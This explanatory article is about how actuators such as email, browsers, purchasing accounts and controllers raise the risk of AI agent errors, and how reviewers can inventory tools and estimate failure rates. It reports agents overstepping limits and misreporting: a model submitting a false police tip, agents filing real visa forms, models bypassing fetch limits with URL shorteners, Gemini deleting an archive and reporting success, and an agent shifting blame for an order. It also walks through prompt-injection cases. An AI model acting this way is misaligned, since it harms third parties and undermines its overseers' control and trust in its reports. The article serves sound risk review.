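# AI agents that send messages, make purchases and operate machinery: why each added actuator raises risk

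## What actuators are and why they make an agent's errors costlier

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent adds software that turns some of that text into actions, such as looking up a stock level, moving a meeting, paying an invoice or changing the temperature of a cold store. Companies now connect agents to inboxes, calendars, purchasing accounts and industrial controllers, and each connection gives the agent another way to affect people and property. "Agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in comments to the US government. Anthropic's working description is systems that "can determine what actions to take and then take them".

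### How an agent works

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a model, instructions and tools as the three parts of an agent. The instructions describe the agent's job in ordinary language. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something.

Suppose someone asks an agent to move Thursday's site visit to next week. The model calls a tool that fetches that week's calendar, and the surrounding software runs the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model picks a free slot, calls a second tool to change the entry, reads the confirmation and tells the user that the visit has moved. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cycle of perceiving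 and acting, and says that an agent differs from a plain chatbot mainly because it manipulates its environment directly instead of only producing text.

An actuator is a tool that changes something outside the agent, such as by sending an email, placing an order or setting a valve. In the calendar example, the tool that changes the entries is an actuator, unlike the one that fetches them. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards agency published after a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools into perception, reasoning and action. The action group includes calendar software, phone calls and robotic arms.

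An agent's reach is everything it can change through its actuators, directly or through the systems they trigger. This reach is often wider than a tool's name suggests. Anthropic describes an agent that has no access to email but finds it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A general-purpose tool, such as a web browser or command line, allows many different actions, so connecting one can let the agent do things that nobody has listed.

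How much an agent can change is separate from how much it does without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts two agents. One has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and the other has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. Adding an actuator to the second agent gives it more ways to act but doesn't change how often it asks.

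Agents go wrong through their own mistakes and through other people's interference. One form of interference is prompt injection, in which someone else plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them. For instance, a supplier's web page might contain a hidden instruction for any visiting agent to forward its user's invoices.

### One misread number in five settings

Imagine an agent that helps run a block of 200 flats. A contractor sends a scanned note saying that the yearly disinfection of the hot-water system needs 1.5 hours of chemical dosing, with the water off throughout. The decimal point is faint, and the agent reads 15 hours.

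The designers had tried the agent only on clean, typed documents, where it read every decimal correctly. The faint scan is an edge case, an unusual situation that the designers did not foresee or test. The agent's weakness with faint print is a hidden failure, a fault that stays unseen until an edge case exposes it. The harm from the mistake depends on where the number goes next.

The building manager asks an agent that can only give written answers how long the job will take, and it replies "15 hours". She remembers that last year's crew left before lunch, checks the note and corrects the figure. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls such errors informational, because the user sees the output before anything outside the conversation changes and can discard it. This protects only users who can spot the error. A manager in her first year might believe the figure and act on it, so an agent with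 no actuators can still cause a loss through a person.

Suppose an agent mistakenly blocks a plant room on the calendar from eight in the morning until eleven at night, and two technicians move other jobs to make way. Somebody shortens the entry the next day, and the loss is a few hours of rearranged work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), uses meetings as its example of an action that an agent can easily put right. It also notes that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. The harm from a wrong calendar entry depends on what people do, or fail to do, because of it.

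In a message to customers, the agent mistakenly tells 200 households that they will have no water for 15 hours. Some arrange to sleep elsewhere, and a dentist on the ground floor cancels a day of patients. A correction can go out within minutes of someone noticing the error, but the dentist still loses the day's appointments.

The agent places a purchase order that books a crew and a pump for 15 hours. The supplier turns away other work and charges a fee when the manager cancels. Such quantity errors already happen on a small scale. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reported that an investor received 72 eggs after his agent put four cartons of 18 in an online shopping cart. The agent first suggested that it had misread a photographed shopping list, but the list didn't include eggs. The agent said the investor had checked out the cart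 himself, which would mean he missed the error when he could have stopped it.

The agent programs the dosing pump to run for 15 hours. The setting goes to a controller, so nobody reads it. Unless a separate safety device cuts the pump off, ten times the intended amount of chemical enters the pipes overnight, and residents use the water in the morning.

The misreading is the same, and equally likely, in all five settings. A model that reads faint print better would help in all of them, but a misreading would still be far more dangerous when the agent controls the pump than when it only writes an answer.

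### What sets the size of the loss

How much harm an agent's error does depends mostly on five properties of the action: whether anyone can reverse it, how many people or objects it affects, how fast it takes effect, how long it goes unnoticed, and whether outsiders bear the loss.

An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effects. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its operator must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The calendar entry can meet all three. The message to tenants fails the third as soon as one of them reads it, even if the agent can delete its own copy.

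Many actions fall between these extremes because someone can compensate for them at a cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can only be compensated for at a cost, and those that cannot be compensated for. It argues that a better model or prompt cannot reduce the cost of undoing an action, and that only changing the tools can, for example by adding a way to cancel. This is right about the cost of each wrong action, but a better model may still take fewer of them, which matters just as much to whoever bears the cost.

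Reversibility also differs from severity. Waghmare and Sufi stress that an action can do serious harm before any compensation arrives. A full refund for the pump, for example, would not help a tenant who had already drunk the water.

The same tool can affect different numbers of people or objects. *AgentAbstain (2026)* tests whether agents hold back when they should not act. One of its instructions begins with archiving a copy of a single file and ends with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking for confirmation, destroyed the archive it had just made and reported success. In another test, a model attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the account lacked the funds.

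IMDA warns that agents decide too quickly for supervisors to catch every unauthorised action before it does harm. It also warns that an early mistake can grow as later steps build on it, as when a made-up inventory figure leads an agent to order far too much or too little.

The longer an accumulating loss goes unnoticed, the larger it grows. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain*, reported that $1.8 million of spending on an AI coding project at Amazon went unnoticed for nearly five months. Delay can also make a reversible action harmful to undo. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files, let a second writer make legitimate changes, and then restored the saved originals. The restoration worked perfectly but erased the second writer's changes.

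When outsiders bear the loss, the organisation running the agent may never see it. The dentist's cancelled appointments, for example, do not appear in the building's accounts. OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk based on factors such as write access, reversibility, account permissions and financial impact. A manager who counted only the building's own money under "financial impact" would rate the messaging tool as low risk.

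### How common actuators have become

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the largest count so far of the tools developers give agents. Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), studied tools published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. UK AISI's summary of the study, also titled *How are AI Agents used?*, compares MCP to a universal plug. A small program called an MCP server makes a calendar, a cryptocurrency wallet or a browser available to any compatible agent. Stein searched two public sites for servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and narrowed 73,338 candidates to 19,388 verified servers offering 177,436 tools.

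Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then sorted the tools into the three classes from NIST's list. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or concepts, and action tools directly modify something external, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. To check the sorting, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools independently, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time.

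A published tool may have no users, so Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, two public registries from which programmers install software. Download figures existed for 3,854 of the servers. On this measure, action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rise was steeper for tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. Tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer accounted for much of the growth. Total downloads also grew, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

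Download counts record installations, but not whether agents called the tools, how often, or with what result. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server, so a developer who installs a browser server only to read web pages adds to the total for its clicking tools. If browser servers carry more action tools than most, this rule exaggerates both the level of action-tool use and its upward trend. The data leave out private tools and many remotely hosted ones, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out rather than what companies run every day.

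NIST's action class also includes code interpreters inside a sandbox, a sealed environment where a mistake changes nothing elsewhere. These are hardly actuators in the sense used here. The figures support the conclusion that developers are installing far more means of action than they did in 2024, and that a growing share are general-purpose. As Stein says, the figures do not measure harm.

### The claim and the decision

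Stein gives the main argument for the claim that each added actuator raises risk. The underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. Agents have deleted live databases, which they could do only because someone had given them tools that allowed it. Anthropic adds that every tool an agent can call gives attackers more to exploit, and that an attacker who manipulates an agent can make it take a bad action, whereas a manipulated chatbot can only give a bad answer. If risk is roughly the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it does, an actuator can increase both.

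This reasoning shows that certain harms need an actuator, but not that every additional actuator increases the total harm. An agent that already controls a browser may be able to buy from any shop on the web, and replacing that access with a narrow purchasing tool that has a spending cap could be safer. A tool that cancels orders is also an actuator, and it may allow mistakes to be corrected sooner. The person who would otherwise do the job can also misread a faint decimal point.

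The claim that each added actuator raises risk needs testing against particular connections. Someone may have asked to give an agent access to a calendar, an inbox, a purchasing account or a factory controller, or the agent may have had that access for months without anyone examining it. Whoever approves or reviews the connection has to compare the agent using the actuator with the same work done without it, and decide whether the benefit justifies the difference in risk.

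## Listing everything an agent can change

A reviewer comparing an agent with and without an actuator needs to know what the actuator lets the agent change. Most agents come with a list of tools, but it gives only names such as "calendar" or "browser". To make an inventory, the reviewer traces each tool on the list to the accounts, systems and people it can affect.

### What to record for each tool

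The reviewer lists every tool and records, for each one, the credential it uses, the operations that credential permits, the systems each operation triggers, and the people outside the organisation whom the tool can affect.

Tools often come in bundles. The 19,388 servers in Stein's count averaged about nine tools each, so someone who connects a server to let an agent read a calendar may also give the agent a tool that deletes entries. A later update can add more tools, so whoever keeps the inventory has to date it and repeat it when the software changes.

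A credential is the password, key or token that a tool presents to another system to show who is acting. The reviewer notes whose account it belongs to and who else uses that account. Tools that need no credential, such as a browser opening a public web page, still need an entry because much of the web accepts input from anyone.

A tool's description may leave out some of the operations it is permitted to perform. The full list is in the permission settings of the system it connects to. For example, a tool described as "checks availability" may hold a token that also permits editing and deleting entries. The extra permission has no effect while the tool only checks availability, but it becomes dangerous if an update adds a delete function, an attacker steals the token, or the agent also has a command line and can use the token directly.

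The reviewer has to ask the people who run each system which rules, scheduled jobs and other programs respond to changes in it, because no settings page lists everything that an operation sets off. Performing each operation once in a test account and checking what else changed will catch some of what they forget. The chains of effects can be long, so it is reasonable to follow each one until it reaches a person who must make a decision or a system that the organisation can't inspect, and to record where it was followed to.

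The last entry covers customers, suppliers, public authorities and anyone else outside the organisation. It also helps to identify irreversible actions.

### Why the tool list understates reach

A browser is one entry in the tool list, but it lets an agent submit any form on the web. The agent can book a table, object to a planning application, report a neighbour to the council or sign a petition, and most of these need no account. If someone has left the browser logged in to a bank or a wholesaler, the agent can also do whatever that person could do there.

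A command line gives an agent access to every program on the machine. An agent without an email tool can still send email if the machine has a mail program. The agent can also create a scheduled job that keeps running after the agent has stopped. Many programs store credentials, so the reviewer has to list those too.

A single email from an agent can start an automated workflow. At some companies, software turns any message sent to a repairs address into a job for a technician, or queues any attached invoice for payment. One address may also deliver to a mailing list of several hundred people. The agent performs the same operation in each case, but the effect depends on rules that someone else wrote, perhaps years earlier.

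Even a tool for reading can send information out. To fetch a web page, a tool sends the page's address to the computer that hosts it, and an address can contain other text. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) showed that an attacker could extract a user's personal details from Claude through a web-reading tool meant to be read-only. Stein's sorting would put such a tool under perception, so a reviewer who inspects only the action tools would miss it.

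Agents can also extend a tool's reach by combining it with an outside service. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that got around limits in their page-fetching tool by using URL shorteners, free public services that replace a long web address with a short one. The limits accurately described the tool on its own, but not what an agent could do with it.

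### Narrow and general-purpose tools

A narrow tool performs one or a few operations, such as adding an entry to one calendar. A reviewer can list these operations, and a tester can try each one. A supervisor can learn more from a log entry that reads "moved meeting 14 to Tuesday" than from one that reads "clicked at this point on the screen". The tool can also reject an impossible request, such as a meeting that ends before it starts.

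General-purpose tools have the advantage of working with more services. Many suppliers and public offices give software no access except through a web form, so an agent without a browser can't deal with them. Building a narrow tool for each one costs money, and each tool needs repair when its service changes. Someone who wants an agent to run occasional errands on unfamiliar sites may have no practical alternative to a browser.

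For a job that can be described in advance, narrow tools let a reviewer list what the agent can change. With a browser, the reviewer can list the logged-in accounts but must describe the rest as "any public form", with "anyone" in the column for outsiders. Those entries are accurate, and they should worry whoever approves the connection. However, a collection of narrow tools can grow until it can change as much as a general-purpose tool, and a narrow tool with a powerful credential stays narrow only as long as its code works as intended.

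### The false homicide tip

"Any public form" can include a police tip form, as one test showed. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved killings. The model filled in the tip form for a real case and submitted it at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

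The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic noted that the model had seen nobody and that the page contained no description. The message asked the police to get in touch, but Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reported that the model gave no name or contact details.

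Anthropic's rules for the model barred logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any destructive submission. They did not forbid sending forms in general, as the company acknowledged in the report that ABC News quoted. The police form needed no login and cost nothing, so the model had to judge whether a false tip counted as destructive. A detective might have said yes, since a false lead wastes an investigator's time and could direct suspicion at somebody who lives on that street.

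An inventory would have shown the gap, because "submit any public form" would have remained on the list after someone crossed out logins, accounts and purchases. Closing the gap is harder, because a search box is also a form, and an agent that isn't allowed to submit any form can't use much of the web. Because the test chose its pages at random, nobody could have listed in advance the people it might affect.

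The police said that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached homicide investigators, but they did not explain why it was flagged. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carries the Associated Press account, adds that the police later found the submission in the website's tip records. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says that the tip entered police records and that the notification email, rather than the tip, went to spam. On either account, a filter that Anthropic neither ran nor knew about kept the tip from investigators. It also kept the error hidden for longer, because no detective read the tip and questioned it.

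Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and on 7 October told the police, who had not known about it. In a statement, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said the company must strengthen its safeguards. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, as Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

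Anthropic published its account on 9 October, along with other cases. In one of those, a model submitted forms to a government website, which Anthropic did not name, when it should have stopped before the final step. Stan, citing the New York Times, reported that Claude agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. This appears to be the same case. None of the applications had been processed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August.

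Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the agents filed the visa forms after practice environments failed to load. If so, an inventory that listed only the practice site the testers meant the agents to use would have missed the real government site they could also reach. Anthropic says that most of the behaviour in its report is "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A reviewer should therefore also list what an agent could reach if its usual route failed. Persistence explains the false tip less well, since no rule against submitting forms stood in the model's way.

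Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair, but the outcome depended partly on a spam filter in Philadelphia and on the State Department not having processed the forms. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests. After it briefed the White House, officials said that AI companies must notify the parties their models affect, as Stan reported. To do that, a company has to know whom its agents have reached.

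### OWASP's three sources of excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, includes "excessive agency" in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025), a list of the main security risks in software built on language models. The term covers weaknesses that let a model's unexpected or manipulated output lead to a damaging action. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, which a reviewer can turn into three questions about each tool:

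- Functionality: can the tool do things that the agent's job does not require?
- Permissions: does the credential allow more, on the system behind the tool, than the job requires?
- Autonomy: can the agent take a high-impact action without anyone checking it first?

In OWASP's example of excessive functionality, a developer who wants an agent to read documents picks a ready-made tool that can also change and delete them. A tool has excessive permissions if it only reads from a database but connects with an account that can also write to it. An agent has excessive autonomy if it deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

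A single tool can fail all three tests. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an assistant has access to a mailbox to summarise incoming messages, but its mail tool can also send. An attacker emails the user a prompt injection, and the assistant searches the mailbox for sensitive information and forwards it. A read-only mail tool, a read-only credential, or a rule that the user must press "send" would each have prevented the forwarding.

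The questions work less well for actions that need no credential. In the Philadelphia case, asking about permissions would have revealed no problem, because the police accept tips from anybody. The functionality question is also hard to answer when the model's job is to perform whatever task suits a random page. Asking about autonomy does reveal that the model could submit a form to a public authority before anyone had looked at it.

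### An inventory for an office assistant

Suppose the manager of the 200 flats wants an assistant to book contractors' visits, answer tenants' routine questions and look up suppliers. It would have a calendar, email and a browser. She asks each system's administrator what is attached to it and fills in this inventory:

| Tool | Credential | Permitted operations | Systems triggered | Outsiders affected |
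|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The manager's own account | Create, change and delete entries in her calendar and two technicians' calendars; invite anyone | Invitation emails; a door system that unlocks the plant room during booked visits | Contractors and other guests |
| Email | The office mailbox, shared with two colleagues | Read, send and delete messages; set up automatic forwarding | Repair jobs created from tenants' messages; a payment queue for attached invoices | 200 households, suppliers, anyone with an email address |
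| Browser | The manager's browser profile, logged in to a wholesaler, an energy supplier and the office webmail | Anything she could do on those sites; submit any public form | Orders, meter readings, official reports | Anyone a website or form concerns |

With this door system, the calendar controls the plant room door, so the mistaken 15-hour booking in the earlier example would also have left the room unlocked until eleven at night. The manager would not have learned this from the calendar tool's description, because the connection is in the door system's settings.

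An agent with both email and a browser can do things it couldn't do with either alone. Most websites let people reset a forgotten password through a link sent to their registered email address. An agent that can read the office mailbox and open links could therefore get into accounts registered to that address, including ones the manager never logged in to for it. To find such cases, she has to consider the tools in pairs. The number of pairs grows quickly, from three with three tools to 45 with ten. If the list is long, it makes sense to start with pairs in which one tool can obtain a password, link or code that the other can use.

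The browser also duplicates the email tool, since the manager's profile is logged in to webmail. If the "send" function were removed from the email tool, the assistant could still send email through the browser. If the assistant already had this browser, the email tool would add almost nothing to what it could do, although the tool might make sending easier and therefore more frequent.

The manager then asks OWASP's questions. None of the assistant's three jobs requires automatic forwarding or placing orders, so the tools have excessive functionality. Booking visits may require changing the technicians' calendars, but not access to the rest of the manager's account. The assistant could also write to all 200 households without anyone reading the message first. The manager now has a list of permissions to consider removing and a more accurate idea of what she is being asked to approve.

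### Signs that an inventory is incomplete

Unexplained outgoing traffic is the clearest sign that the inventory is wrong, for example when an agent that is supposed to work offline connects to an outside address, or one that is supposed to contact only two services connects to a third. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

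Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts in which Claude also had access, including one with a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as serious. A company with one office assistant can do the same on a small scale by comparing every address the agent contacts with the inventory, even when nothing seems wrong.

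If an agent has its own account with a service, the actions in the agent's log should match those in the service's log. An action that appears only in the service's log came from a route missing from the inventory or from somebody else who has the credential. Shared accounts make this comparison difficult. If an AI assistant and two employees all send from the office mailbox, the mail system's log records that the office sent a message but may not record who wrote it.

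Unused permissions are easy to overlook. Suppose that for six months the assistant's calendar credential has allowed it to delete entries, but it has never deleted one. The job may not require deletion, or it may involve a yearly clear-out that nobody mentioned to the reviewer. The person who set up the connection may know which. Until someone finds out, deletion belongs in the inventory because the assistant can still do it.

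## Estimating how often an agent will fail, including failures tests have not shown

Once a reviewer knows what an agent can change, the next step is to estimate its failure rate, which is the share of its actions that are wrong. Published scores usually give instead the share of test tasks that a model completed with one attempt at each.

Suppose the manager's office assistant handles 98 of 100 test emails correctly. It might fail on a random 2% of all emails, or it might handle every typed email correctly and fail on every faint scan. Both average 98%, but if only scans fail, she can send them to a person and avoid nearly all the errors. If the failures are random, she has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two agents. Accuracy also counts a misformatted reply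 and a deleted file as one failure each. They keep rule-breaking out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average.

An agent's success rate on whole tasks also differs from its success rate on individual actions. If it gets each action right 99% of the time and a task takes ten actions, about one task in ten will contain a mistake.

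### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose an agent has an unknown failure rate p. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, a tester looks for the p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

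p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 such sets of n trials would have no failures.

An assistant that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. If it takes 50 actions a day, or 18,250 a year, up to 55 of them could be wrong, though the true number may be zero. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, equal to 600 days of the assistant's work. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean nearly two failures a year.

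One failure in the 1,000 trials raises the upper bound to about 0.47%. If a developer then rewrites the agent's instructions to prevent that failure, the earlier successes belong to a slightly different agent, so strictly the count starts again from zero. Switching to a new model also resets the count.

The trials also have to be independent. Running one email through the agent 1,000 times shows how consistently it handles that email, but tells us very little about how it will handle other emails.

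### When test cases do not resemble real use

The rule of three also assumes that the test cases resemble the agent's real work. This is usually the first assumption to fail, because people write tests from the work they remember and miss the edge cases that would expose hidden failures.

Suppose 2% of the assistant's work is unusual, and so are 2% of the 1,000 trials, or 20 cases. If all 20 go well, the failure rate on unusual cases could still be about 14%. The assistant meets 365 such cases a year, so about 51 could go wrong, which is nearly all of the 55 failures possible under the overall bound. If the tester had used only clean, typed documents, the 1,000 successes would not rule out failure in all 365 unusual cases.

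Agents often face longer inputs in use than in tests. A test inbox may hold a few dozen messages and a real one many thousands, and at least one user has gained false confidence from trying an agent on a small inbox. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tests them on a simulated bank with 698 documents covering products, policies and procedures. An average task requires information from about 19 of those documents. Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that in March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of these tasks on the first try, although leading models routinely passed more than 80% on its older tests in airline, retail and telecom support. When Sierra gave the agent the right documents, the best score rose only to about 40%. The volume of text therefore explains part of the difficulty, and much of the rest comes from having to apply several interacting policies in the right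 order.

Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled mild format changes well, including renamed fields, reordered data and different date formats. Rewording the user's instruction caused more errors, though how many varied considerably between models. An agent may therefore pass every test of "cancel my subscription" and still mishandle "end my plan". The tests covered only some of the variations agents meet in practice, and did not include others such as a faint decimal point.

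Real instructions can also conflict or be unclear. The manager may have a standing rule against visits before nine, while a contractor writes that he can come only at half past seven. In the baseline results on CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80% of the basic tasks on all three attempts, but only 46% of those that required resolving an ambiguity. Someone who tested only the basic tasks would have overestimated how reliably it handles unclear requests.

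The rule of three assumes that inputs arrive at random, which is not true of hostile text. An attacker keeps trying inputs until one works, so a failure that ordinary mail would trigger once in a million messages may happen the first day someone looks for it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the places where attackers can plant instructions. In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker that adapted to each agent's replies achieved its aim in more than 90% of runs.

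### Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

For some actuators, even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, the test would still take more than three centuries.

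In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot solve this problem. They examined three approaches. Ordinary testing takes an impractically large number of trials. Reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly programmers have been finding and fixing faults, don't remove the need for those trials. The third approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions check one another. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both will fail together only once in 100 million runs. But that figure depends on independence, which testing cannot establish at such low rates. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels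 of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

Both papers are about conventional software. Testers have less evidence about a language model, because nobody can rule out a fault by reading its weights, as an engineer can by reading a short program. The argument matters less for a calendar, where a manager might accept a mistake a month and can check for that rate with a few thousand trials. No practical number of trials would be enough for the dosing pump, so its safety has to depend on something people can verify in another way, such as a mechanical limit on how much chemical the pump can deliver.

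### Succeeding every time

Much smaller tests can still show whether an agent is consistent. In June 2024 Sierra launched τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer and changes records in a database. Its developers introduced a score called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep the one that works. Pass^k is more relevant for someone whose agent sends messages or places orders, because every attempt takes effect.

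*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that in the first *τ-bench* results, OpenAI's GPT-4o, now long out of date, succeeded 61% of the time on retail tasks but succeeded eight times in a row on only 25% of them. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time. The agent must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, and a reviewer who identifies the dependable ones can restrict the agent to those.

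*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 555 tasks involving simulated customer records, in areas such as retail, travel and payments. A system passed a task only if it met every requirement, which could cover its actions, its reply and the final state of the records. The best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds. The equal totals hid changes in 30 tasks, 15 from pass to fail and 15 from fail to pass.

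*Incident-Arena* (2026) found a wider gap on harder work between success on a single attempt and success on every attempt, though its figures are rough because it used only 20 tasks. The table shows both rates.

| Test | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra's banking tasks | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (4 attempts) |
| Sierra's banking tasks | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (4 attempts) |
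| *Incident-Arena* | GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 32.8% (5 attempts) |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% (3 attempts) |

Scores on the banking tasks have since risen. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, but the page doesn't give a pass^k score.

Even on questions that people find easy, models are less consistent than their averages suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, and these five models passed an average of 86% of the groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on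 single tries and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a test exposes only the second kind. To find questions that a model always gets wrong, a tester needs to try different ones, which may have to be very close to those the model can answer. In one group of four variants about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers to that variant and 11 to the other three combined. The researchers had checked that all four shared the same logic and had clear answers.

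That pattern is also relevant to Butler and Finelli's doubt that failures are independent. When several models failed in the same group, they tended to fail on the same variant more often than chance would predict. A second model that checks the first may therefore miss the cases the first gets wrong.

Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and in 40% of the cases examined the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Such near misses are hard to notice in a purchase order. The exam overstates how often models fail on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. They also gave the models no tools. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, and nobody measured whether a person could get 16 in a row. People did worst on logic and arithmetic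 and best on images, roughly the reverse of the models. Replacing a person with an agent may therefore reduce the number of errors while introducing some that colleagues aren't used to looking for.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes a widely quoted measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

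The time horizon helps someone judge whether an agent could do a long job at all, but it doesn't give the failure rate on a short one. Two models could both have a 27-hour horizon while one gets a five-minute booking wrong once in 100 attempts and the other once in 10,000. Telling them apart would take hundreds of bookings, since by the rule of three about 300 without an error are needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. METR's tasks are also largely software work whose answers a program can check, while an assistant writing to 200 households has no such check. Few people would connect a purchasing account to an agent that got half its orders wrong, so a horizon measured at 50% success is of little use in that decision.

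### Tests of harmful actions

An agent that fails a task may have done something harmful or may have left the job unfinished. *CRM-Agent-Bench* separates the two. In 165 of its tasks, the agent had to avoid certain actions, such as using another customer's details or changing a record that the request did not concern. The 16 systems made 2,640 attempts at these tasks, and in 232 of them (8.8%) the agent took at least one prohibited action. In another 644, it took none but failed to do the job properly.

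A violation rate of 8.8% is worrying for someone connecting an actuator, but it isn't an estimate for ordinary office work. Some tasks contained requests meant to lead the agent into breaking a rule, and the count includes forbidden calls that the tool rejected. However, as Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could also avoid a violation by doing nothing, or because it never got access to the relevant tool. The 91.2% of attempts without a violation therefore don't all show good judgement.

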